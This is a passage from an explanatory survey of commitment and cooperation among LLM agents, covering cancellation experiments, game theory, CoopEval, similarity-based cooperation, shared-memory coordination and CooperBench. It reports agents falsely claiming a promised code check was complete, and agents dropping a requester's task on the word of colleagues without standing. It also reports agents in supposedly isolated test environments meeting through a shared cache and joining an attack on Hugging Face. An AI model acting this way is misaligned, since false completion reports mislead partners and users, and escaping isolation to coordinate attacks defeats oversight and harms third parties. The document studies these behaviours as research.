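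GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful when a message left room for doubt. Without the policy, it consulted the requester after 92% of colleagues' hints and 89% of their second-hand reports that the requester had cancelled. When a manager made the same kind of report, it never consulted the requester. It seems to have relied on the sender's rank rather than their standing, even though a manager can be as wrong as anyone else about what Alice said.

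Most models also obeyed a colleague, Bob, who told them to go ahead after the requester had cancelled. Without the policy, five of the six did so in 67% to 100% of episodes, often before the condition was met, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Wei and colleagues count this as reviving a promise at the request of someone who had no authority to revive it. One could argue that Bob is also entitled to ask for a room, so his message could create a new promise to him. That defence works less well for agents that booked the room before the agenda was final.

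### What the added information fixed

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised releases by Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol, but it didn't stop the smaller models' overrides. To find out what the agents lacked, Wei and colleagues replaced the policy with other information. The first addition was a statement that a promise belongs to the person who received it, and that only they or someone they name can release the agent. The second was a record of the promise, its creditor and any delegate, shown after every message. The third was the same record with a status line that changed when someone with standing released the agent. Each cell in the table gives the override rate followed by the rate of unauthorised release, both in per cent.

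| Model | Nothing added | Principle | Record of creditor | Record with status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 18 | 72 / 15 | 63 / 19 | 24 / 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 19 | 46 / 13 | 74 / 3 | 32 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 61 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 49 | 58 / 43 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 / 58 | 33 / 55 | 37 / 19 | 3 / 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 64 | 6 / 37 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 / 28 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

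Most models were less willing to drop a promise on someone else's word when they knew whom they owed. Only the status line substantially reduced overrides, and it didn't help Llama. Wei and colleagues conclude that information about the creditor alone can make overrides worse. However, their record still described the promise as an "open commitment" after Alice had cancelled it. Agents' trust in that false status may explain the extra overrides better than anything they learned about Alice.

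#### A ledger that the agent keeps

An ordinary office assistant has no experimenter to update its records. Wei and colleagues therefore gave five of the models a ledger with two tools, one for adding a promise and one for changing its status. The software entered the first promise, and the agent had to record any change after that. The researchers left out GPT-6.1 Sol because it had no overrides to fix.

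When agents had the ledger but no policy, overrides fell from 67% to 6% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 53% to 4% for Gemma, and to zero for two other models, while Llama still had 24%. But the agents also recorded releases by people who had no standing, in 42% to 85% of the relevant episodes. Gemma's unauthorised releases, after subtracting the baseline, rose from 11% to 55%. Once an agent had recorded that Bob had cancelled Alice's booking, it acted on that mistaken record.

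The added policy specified which cancellations the agents should record. The figures below give the share of episodes each model handled correctly. An agent that dropped a promise because of a delegate or a true fact was correct only if it also told the requester.

| Model | Neither | Policy | Ledger | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
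| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |

The improvement over the policy alone is large only for GPT-6 Luna, and for the other models it could be due to chance. GPT-6 Luna also did better with its own ledger and the policy than with any of the researchers' records without the policy, the best of which got it to 63%. It needed both a record of what had happened and a rule about whose statements counted.

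### From one-way promises to joint commitments

These agents could track an obligation without regarding themselves as under one. An agent that follows a policy on who may cancel requests may treat it like any other office rule. Its behaviour without the policy is more informative, because nobody has told it that standing matters. In that condition, GPT-6.1 Sol was 59 percentage points more likely to drop a promise for someone with standing than for someone without, compared with 5 points for Llama. But GPT-6.1 Sol still usually obeyed a colleague's direct cancellation.

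The promises also ran only from an assistant to a person. Alice could release the assistant, but she had no part of her own to do, so she never needed the assistant to release her. Two agents working as peers would each owe the other something, and either might want to stop.

Any one member of the standing set can release the assistant, so the set also doesn't describe how a joint commitment ends. On Gilbert's account, all the parties must agree to end one. A ledger for joint commitments would therefore have to record each party's consent and keep the commitment open until all of them have consented. The records that some teams of coding agents use for individual tasks don't do this.

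An experimenter could test this by having three agents agree to proofread a manual together. One would then ask to stop, and one of its partners would say yes before the other had answered. If the agent asking to stop understood the agreement as Gilbert does, it would keep working or ask again until both partners had agreed, and then stop. Permission from a fourth agent outside the project should make no difference, unless the operator had authorized that agent to reassign the others.

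## Cooperation without joint commitment

AI agents that form joint commitments badly, or not at all, may still be able to cooperate. Whether cooperation needs joint commitment depends on which of three claims is meant:

1. Nobody can cooperate at all without a joint commitment.
2. Partners need one to keep cooperating when each could gain by letting the other down.
3. Partners need one for the kind of cooperation in which they owe each other their parts.

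The neighbour who clears boxes off the landing helps the carriers without having agreed to anything, so the broadest claim is false. The claim about conflicting incentives is harder to judge, and most of the relevant experiments concern it.

### Why cooperation might need commitment

In Tomasello's evolutionary account, early humans came to depend on food that nobody could get alone, such as large game. Anyone who couldn't find a partner went hungry, and people avoided partners who had let others down. Each hunter needed to know that the other wouldn't leave to chase a passing hare, and needed the other to believe the same of them. A joint commitment met both needs, because the partners agreed in advance that either could call the other to account. But even if human cooperation arose this way, other animals or machines could come to cooperate in a different way.

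Gilbert argues that joint commitments make cooperation more stable. On Bratman's account, if one of two people carrying something together gets bored and gives up their intention, the other may give up theirs too. Gilbert holds that a joint commitment lacks this weakness because neither partner can cancel it alone. She adds that a collective goal can move people who have no personal interest in it. For example, "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward.

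Joint commitments could also reduce uncertainty. Before two people lift a table, each may wonder whether the other wants to, who will take the heavier end, and whether they have the same plan. They can settle all of this in a few seconds if one says, "Shall we? You go first," the other says, "Yes," and they believe each other.

Hume described two farmers who have trouble with that last condition. Their corn ripens at different times, and each needs the other's help to harvest it. The farmer with the later crop doesn't help, because he expects that his neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once her harvest is safe. Both lose their harvests. Even if she promises to help him later, she will still have the same selfish reason to stay at home when his corn ripens. Gilbert can say that she will then owe the farmer her help, but this reassures him only if she tends to do what she owes.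 Guilt or concern for her reputation might make her do so, but either could also make her help without a promise, in which case the promise might be unnecessary.

A defender of commitment could answer that these motives depend on a sense of what others expect. People feel guilty about disappointing expectations, and a promise makes those expectations clear.

### Bratman's reply

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman argues that partners' intentions can support each other without any obligation. He imagines two people travelling to Boston together, and gives three reasons why each might keep intending to go as long as the other does. The trip may be no fun alone. Each may need the other's help to board the plane. Or they may have exchanged promises. In that last case a moral obligation supports their intentions, but Bratman treats it as a special case. For any of these reasons,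 each traveller can to some extent trust the other to continue.

His other example is a string quartet. The cellist and the viola player keep in time with each other because each intends that they play the piece together. Even if all four players insisted that they owed each other nothing, they could still play together. Gilbert could reply that people who openly start playing together have expressed their readiness to commit, whatever they say about obligations. But it is hard to see what the commitment would add to the performance.

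A joint commitment could add something if one of the players got a better offer. Bratman says only that each intention persists "other things equal", and they are no longer equal if someone offers the cellist twice the money to play elsewhere that night. The others' wish to play gives her no reason to refuse unless she cares about them or the quartet. If she leaves, the others lose their reason to rehearse too, because their intentions depended on hers.

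Bratman's players are in a stag hunt, where each wants to continue as long as the others do. Gilbert worries about what happens when the payoffs change and the quartet faces something more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### What an assurance changes in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, hunting stag is the better choice only when *p*, the probability that the other player hunts stag, is above three quarters. A player who thinks *p* is one half should therefore hunt hare.

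Suppose the other person now says "I'll hunt stag." People who mean to hunt stag always say this, and people who mean to hunt hare say it with probability *q*. The hunter's new estimate is

*p* = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

*p* is above three quarters whenever *q* is below one third. If one hare hunter in ten would say "stag", *p* rises to about 0.91 and hunting stag is worth about 3.6, compared with 3 for hare. The assurance can work without binding anyone, and even if it is sometimes false, as long as hare hunters give it seldom enough. They gain nothing by giving it falsely.

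Experience can raise *p* without anyone speaking. Hume's rowers can see each other's oars moving, and people who have hunted together for years don't need to ask whether the others will cooperate. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, though, assurance doesn't help, so cooperation requires changing something other than *p*.

### Playing again

One possible change is that the players may meet again. Suppose that in each round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator (*T*, for temptation), 3 if both cooperate (*R*, for reward), 1 if both defect (*P*, for punishment) and 0 for cooperating against a defector. After each round, they play another with probability δ.

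Both players cooperate until one defects, and then defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating can expect a total of

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

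With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, so two selfish players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. If they knew which round would be the last, both would defect in it, neither would then have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The table gives the expected totals when δ is 0.8, which means five rounds on average.

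| | Other cooperates until you defect | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate until the other defects** | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| **You always defect** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each player now does best by matching the other, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, as Skyrms points out. It is an easy one, because cooperating is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the other player will reciprocate. An assurance that would be worthless in a single round could therefore be useful at the start of a long series.

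Reputation extends this reasoning to players who may never meet again. If future partners can find out that a player defected, and respond by defecting themselves, that player loses the benefits of their cooperation. But those partners have to interpret the record correctly. If Ann refuses to help Bob because Bob has let several people down, someone who sees only her refusal will take her for a defector.

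### Fines, mediators and thinking as a team

A penalty can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. Suppose that anyone who defects has to pay a fine *f*.

| Your payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 − *f* | 1 − *f* |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is better when the fine *f* is above 2. If the other player defects, a fine above 1 is enough. Any fine above 2 therefore makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. The threshold is the same if the defector pays the fine to the other player, as in many contracts.

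Players who accept such a contract make an agreement, and Gilbert explains agreements as joint commitments, so she could say that the players have one. But their cooperation depends on someone collecting the fine. The fine makes defecting the worse option, so even a player who felt no obligation would cooperate.

A mediator makes cooperation possible without fines. Each player can choose a move or delegate the choice to the mediator, a third party whose rule both players know. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, but if only one does, it defects for that player. If the other player delegates, a player gets 3 by delegating too and 1 by defecting directly. If not, delegating and defecting give the same result. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting and sometimes better.

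Team reasoning changes the question players ask themselves without changing the game. The economist Michael Bacharach proposed that people who think of themselves as members of a group ask "What should we do?" and then do their part in the answer. In this prisoner's dilemma, the pair gets 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a team reasoner cooperates. In the stag hunt, two team reasoners both choose stag without having to guess what the other will do. People who face the same danger or a common rival can come to think of themselves as a group without having agreed to anything. But a team reasoner whose partner thinks only of themselves gets 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, and the theory doesn't give the team reasoner standing to complain.

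### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these arrangements using the same language models and the same four games. The first game was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In the second, the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from 2 to 5, and the one who undercuts the other gets a bonus. In the third, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The fourth game was a public goods game for three players.

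The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. All are now well behind the leading models. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every other, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They then rescaled the scores so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

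They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned most. They started with equal shares of each model and, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of the models that did better against the current mix.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Average score, equal shares | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | More rounds with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
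| Reputation, simple | New partners, with a record of each one's past rounds | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, detailed | The same, plus the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | An option to delegate the choice | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Payments that depend on what players do | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the five newer models defected almost every time, whether they used reasoning or not. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other. The scores of nearly 1 reflect the mix of models that remained, and no model had learned to behave differently.

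Cooperation in the repeated games is the best evidence against the claim that stable cooperation needs a joint commitment. The agents had conflicting incentives in every round and no way to make an agreement or have one enforced, yet they got more than half of the possible gain. Gilbert could suggest that they expressed readiness to commit by cooperating openly. But across all the arrangements, the models most often explained their choices by their own payoffs and by what counts as a stable strategy. Those reasons would be enough to explain cooperation without any commitment.

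#### What the scores leave open

Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that it made little difference under repetition. The formula above predicts this, because the threshold for their payoffs is also 0.5 and all the values they tried were above it. A value of 0.3 would have been a better test, because if the models had kept cooperating, their stated concern with payoffs would not have explained it.

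Reputation did worst, although in theory the detailed version can sustain cooperation as well as the other arrangements. The models even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that contracts and mediators may be easier for agents to understand because the changed incentives are explicit, whereas agents have to interpret a history. He also points out that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. For contracts and mediators, by contrast, every agent proposed one and the group voted. The ranking may therefore reflect these particular designs more than reputation or contracts in general.

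Contracts also let some agents profit at the expense of others. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it could have earned from full cooperation without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. The average score can be high even when most people would call the terms unfair.

Some models also struggled with the stag hunt, which the researchers ran separately. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose stag. Every arrangement except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

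Mediators and contracts are a kind of commitment, since an agent that delegates its move can't take it back and one that signs a contract can't avoid the payment. They show that software can bind agents. Without any arrangement, the models almost always defected, which suggests that they need something to sustain cooperation when their interests conflict, but it need not be a joint commitment.

### Partners who expect to choose alike

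Two copies of the same program might also cooperate because each knows that the other will probably reason as it does, and so treats its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Under evidential decision theory, this is a reason to cooperate, because the best act is the one that would be the best news about the outcome. Under causal decision theory, it is not, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

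Suppose two players with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are set to cooperate. One considers defecting and thinks the other will make the same switch with probability *b*. Defecting is then worth 1 × *b* + 5 × (1 − *b*), or 5 − 4*b*, while cooperating is worth 3, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half.

Earlier theorists let agents read each other's source code. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, looked for ways agents could cooperate with less than full transparency. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested similarity-based cooperation on nine language models. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100%, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

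When given a similarity score, six of the nine models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning like a causal decision theorist. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but in none at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. The models seldom mentioned the welfare of the group, which suggests that they were not reasoning as a team. Similarity also increased cooperation much less in a game with more than two players.

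The models did not reliably distinguish meaningful scores from random ones. In one version, the prompt said that the researchers had calculated the score from random dice rolls or coin tosses. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored these random scores while cooperating on meaningful ones, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. People can make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues note that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

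The researchers also calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to existing tests. With scores based on moral dilemmas, pairs of models gained about 73% of what full cooperation would have added. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the models' answers differed so much that the resulting scores led to a gain of about 2%. But when the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the gain rose to 62%. Agents that overestimate how alike they are may cooperate more, but they are easier to exploit.

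Some evidence suggests that similarity between models affects cooperation even if nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports on 276 pairs of models in eight games. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more, though they also produced less novel work.

None of this requires a commitment. If a partner with a score of 95% defects, the agent that trusted the score made a bad prediction, but its partner has not broken a commitment.

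### Traces in a shared store

Agents can also coordinate through traces they leave in their environment. Biologists call this stigmergy, a term they first used for termites, which build nests by responding to each other's earlier work. A walker who follows a path worn by others does something similar without having met them.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* describes groups of four agents that nobody had told about each other. Two agents in each group had halves of the same problem. In one group, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 and another the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number. Each wrote its own sum (34 and 39) in the shared store of notes, checked the store again, found the other sum and submitted 1,326.

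In early November 2026, the researchers tested what this depended on by giving some agents a private store that looked the same as the shared one. With a shared store, both agents in a pair running GPT-6 Astra got the right answer in 49 of 50 groups in one implementation and 47 of 50 in another, but no pair did with private stores.

The coordination also depended on a few words in the instructions. When the researchers removed "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of groups in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both implementations. All the agents that needed a partner's number still checked the store once at the start, when it was empty. Other models failed for a different reason. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote down its half of the answer, so its partner had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing numbers in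 the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 and the three other models tested almost always used them.

The agents seem to have been writing for their own use and to have helped each other only as a side effect. When instructed to check again, GPT-6 Astra wrote down its half in all 50 groups, whether the store was shared or private. Of the 381 agents in the main experiment that needed a partner's number and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned any other party in their recorded reasoning.

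This is evidence against the claim that all cooperation needs joint commitment, if benefiting a partner by accident counts as cooperation. We can learn little from it about cooperation when incentives conflict, because no agent had anything to lose by leaving its notes where others could find them.

Coordination of this kind can also be dangerous. The same paper describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments found each other through a shared software cache and turned part of it into a message board. The evaluation group METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

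### Cooperation in which partners owe something

The experiments don't test the claim about what partners owe each other. An agent that defects after its partner has defected may be punishing a wrong or just following a profitable strategy, and its payoff is the same in either case. Similarly, if a carrier pays the agreed fine and walks off, the other may see the fine as the price of leaving and consider the matter settled, or see it as a penalty for a breach and still feel let down. CoopEval's contracts would work equally well with agents that held either view.

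Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of cooperation needs joint commitment. Gilbert thinks joint commitment may well be the only source of directed obligations. If she is right, partners who owe it to each other to do their parts must be jointly committed, and no experiment that measures payoffs could show otherwise. Bratman traces such obligations to ordinary morality, so on his view partners can owe each other something without being jointly committed in Gilbert's sense.

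The difference could matter in practice when something happens that nobody planned for. Players in CoopEval's games had between two and four possible moves, so a contract could cover them all. A contract between two people carrying a table upstairs would need clauses for events such as a doorbell ringing, a sore back or a landing that is too narrow. If each owes it to the other to help get the table upstairs, they don't need to list these events in advance. An agent that cooperates only because of a contract has no reason to help with anything the contract leaves out, unless it expects to need the same partner again.

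## Teams of coding agents: broken promises and software remedies

Two agents that write different parts of the same program have no reason to exploit each other, because the program works only if both parts do. They are more like the two carriers than like players in a prisoner's dilemma. If one of them doesn't do what it said it would, it can't be because it would get a better payoff by doing something else.

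Programmers keep a project's files in a repository. Each programmer edits a separate copy, and software then merges the edits. If two people change the same lines differently, the merge produces a conflict that someone has to resolve. A merge without conflicts can still leave a program that doesn't work, for example when one programmer has renamed a function that the other's code still calls by its old name. Tests, small programs that run the code and check the results, should catch this.

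### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source projects. In each task, both agents start from the same code and each must add one feature. In one example, one agent makes images editable while the other adds backups, and both have to change the code that saves images. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so they knew the features could coexist.

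The agents work in separate workspaces and can't see each other's edits, but can message each other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks. A single agent adding both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.

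People can divide this work successfully. In the version of the study that Khatua and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2026, pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Lack of coding skill doesn't fully explain the difference, because pairs running the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could add its own feature alone.

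The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not reliably make the pairs more successful. Khatua and colleagues suggest that the agents agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on exact line ranges but never discussed the values their code had to share.

The researchers read the records of 50 failures and assigned each a main cause.

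| Cause | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent explained its plans, but the other worked as if that code wouldn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or promised something its partner couldn't check |
| Communication | 26% | An agent left a question unanswered or didn't pass on what its partner needed |

The commitment row covers only 16 failures. We can't tell from it how often agents break their promises, because the researchers didn't count the promises agents kept.

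### The missing check

In the researchers' main example of a commitment failure, one agent promised to add a "bypass check" at lines 100 to 104 of a file, to run first in the get() function. It later reported, with a tick mark, that the work was complete. Its partner believed this and built on it, but the check wasn't there after the merge.

The agent seems to have done two things wrong. It didn't deliver the check, and it told its partner that it had. Suppose one carrier promises to prop the front door open and later calls "Done!" when the door is shut. If the first carrier had said nothing, the other carrier might have looked. The false report did more damage than the broken promise because it removed the partner's reason to look.

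Khatua and colleagues don't separate breaking a commitment from falsely reporting that it was kept. They define "broken commitment", one of the symptoms they list, as a confident claim of completion when the promised change is absent. An agent that failed to do its part but never claimed to have done it would not fit this definition. False claims of completion can also occur without a partner agent, as when the small models in Tang and colleagues' study told users "Reminder set" after setting nothing.

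The merged code alone can't show why the check is missing. The agent may never have written it. Or the agent may have written it and later deleted it, or the merge may have removed it. In the last case, the report was true when the agent made it, but the agent had still promised something about the merged program. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by saving a copy of the agent's workspace whenever it reports that something is finished.

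Coding agents can fail to cooperate without breaking a promise. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes an agent that warned its partner not to add a section of code that included the first agent's work, because their changes would conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and did so. It had received the warning but never agreed to follow it, so it broke no commitment.

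### Newer models and shared code

One popular conclusion from the January figures, that a team of agents does worse than one agent, is out of date. A May 2026 report by one of CooperBench's maintainers (ProKil, 2026, *docs*) compared several set-ups using GPT-5.5 on 50 of the pairs. A single agent solved 48%, while agents that could only exchange messages, the set-up closest to the original, solved 26%, so a newer model had not removed the original problem. But agents that could also share code through git, a standard tool for exchanging and merging edits, solved 56%, and a more organised team solved 62%.

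That team had a lead, who combined the work, and a member. They shared a task list and a folder where they could leave code for each other. Without the folder, the number of pairs solved fell from 31 to 15, and without the task list it fell to 20. The software also let an agent send a formal request and wait for a formal reply, much like a proposal and an acceptance. Without this feature, the number solved rose to 35. Seeing a partner's code seems to have helped the team more than formal requests did.

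CooperBench (2026) then reported results for nearly all the tasks.

| Set-up, all with GPT-5.5 | Tasks solved | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with shared git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, no formal requests | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The shared-git pairs had beaten the single agent on the 50-pair sample but lost to it here, so their earlier win was probably chance. The team kept its advantage but took longer, because the lead typically worked for another two minutes after the member had finished. When the full team failed, the merged code usually wouldn't run, so the problem was still in combining the parts.

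All these percentages are approximate. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later excluded 183 of the 652 pairs as broken. On a sample of 47 of the remaining pairs, CooperBench's ordinary two-agent teams still did worse than a single agent.

### Agreements that mean different things

Agents can fail together even when both keep every agreement they think they have made. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze. Each copy had about half its squares hidden, but together the two showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, so the task was a long series of small proposals and acceptances.

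The agents' score is (*a* − *b*) / *a*, where *a* is the number of steps in the shortest route from start to goal and *b* is the number of steps from their last valid position to the goal. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. The researchers tested 32 models, most released in 2025 and a few older. Nearly all scored lower when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone. For most, this was true even when the single agent had to combine the same two half-hidden maps.

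In one conversation, two agents running Grok 3 discussed the square (1, 2). One meant row 1, column 2, and the other meant column 1, row 2. The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), which are the same squares on either reading, so nothing alerted the agents to the mistake. The first agent had also misread its own map. Both were cooperative, and one apologised for a suggestion that its partner had rejected. But they could have agreed to move to (1, 2) and then gone to different squares, each keeping the agreement as it understood it.

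Having a stronger model conduct the first few turns before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. This suggests that the start of the conversation, when the agents settle what their words refer to, matters most.

### Two requests for the same code

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) studies agents working for different people. Each agent receives one person's request and, by default, doesn't know that the other agent exists. Unlike CooperBench's agents, they therefore don't start with a shared goal, but neither gains if the other fails.

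The study has two kinds of task. In complementary tasks, the two pieces of code have to fit together, as when one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses its result. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, though a more careful solution can satisfy both people. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

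| Set-up | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents with free messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two agents told to agree on each change | 22% | 71% |
| Two agents with messages and each other's requests | 56% | 83% |

In the third and fourth set-ups, the improvement over unaware agents could be due to chance. Three other models, each run with two sets of coding software, showed the same broad pattern. When the researchers gave Opus 4.8 the tests, a single agent solved 98% of contradictory tasks, but two unaware agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved only 38%. So agents that can each finish their own part may still produce parts that don't fit together.

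The messages were better than those in CooperBench. Most conversations were about the relevant code, and agents reached a concrete agreement, for example on a name or on who would edit what, in 59% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 74% on complementary tasks. But agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. They left about a third of the messages unread and read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit, which makes it hard to keep to a plan.

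Some pairs agreed on a correct design, tried to follow it and still failed. In some cases each agent left the merging to the other, or both stayed out of the disputed code. Small differences in names or punctuation style also caused conflicts. Khatua and colleagues' word "commitment" doesn't fit such failures well, because neither agent went back on the agreement, which left out something they both needed.

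Agents that had read each other's requests were much more likely to decide who owned the disputed code. On contradictory tasks, they did so in 85% of conversations. Runs in which they assigned an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs in which they didn't. The agents chose whether to assign an owner, so the tasks where they did may have been easier. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requests and the other withdrew, so they no longer had to coordinate.

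### The duty to tell a partner

Computer scientists studied how teams of agents should handle such situations long before language models existed. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers in a convoy, where A leads and B follows until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can no longer intend to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away without telling B.

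The convoy can break up even if neither driver would do this. B may wonder whether A has given up when A turns a corner, and A may conclude that B now knows the way when B stops with engine trouble. So each driver needs to be able to count on the other for a signal.

Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint persistent goal. Two agents, *x* and *y*, have such a goal to make *p* true, for a reason *q*, if three conditions hold:

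1. They mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both want it to become true.
3. They mutually believe that each has at least a "weak goal" to achieve *p*, and this lasts until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it never will be, or that *q* no longer holds.

In symbols, with MB for what *x* and *y* mutually believe:

JPG(*p*, *q*) = MB(¬*p*) ∧ MG(*p*) ∧ UNTIL([MB(*p*) ∨ MB(□¬*p*) ∨ MB(¬*q*)], WMG(*p*))

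MG is the mutual goal in the second condition, and WMG is the mutual belief in weak goals in the third. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ mean "not", "and" and "or", □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true, and UNTIL(*a*, *b*) means that *b* stays true until *a* is true. The duty to tell comes from the definition of a weak goal, where ◇ means "at some point":

WG(*x*, *p*) = [¬BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*)] ∨ [BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(*p*))] ∨ [BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(□¬*p*))]

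An agent with a weak goal is in one of three states. It doesn't yet believe that *p* is true and wants it to be, it believes that *p* is true and wants both partners to know that, or it believes that *p* is impossible and wants both partners to know that.

Suppose A discovers that he can't lead B home. In this theory, agents don't pursue what they believe to be impossible, so A drops the goal. But the partners don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible, so the third condition still requires A to have a weak goal. He can now meet that condition only by wanting B to know that the goal is impossible. He keeps that aim until B knows, and since talking is the usual way to achieve it, the theory predicts that he will tell B.

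This resembles the duty to give notice that people recognised in Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's surveys. But notice is enough only if the goal has been achieved or is impossible. A driver who is merely bored can't leave just by saying so. Both partners would have to believe that *q* no longer holds, which Levesque and colleagues say can amount to an agreement to dissolve the commitment. That is close to Gilbert's rule, although they define the commitment only in terms of beliefs and goals, without any obligations between the partners.

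The missing bypass check exposes a gap in the theory. If the agent believed it had added the check, it did what the theory requires by telling its partner. The partner believed the report, so they mutually believed the work was complete, and by the theory's definition their joint goal ended even though the check didn't exist. Levesque and colleagues do point out that someone who has fulfilled a contract must be prepared to show it, which is why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver.

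### Commitments as records

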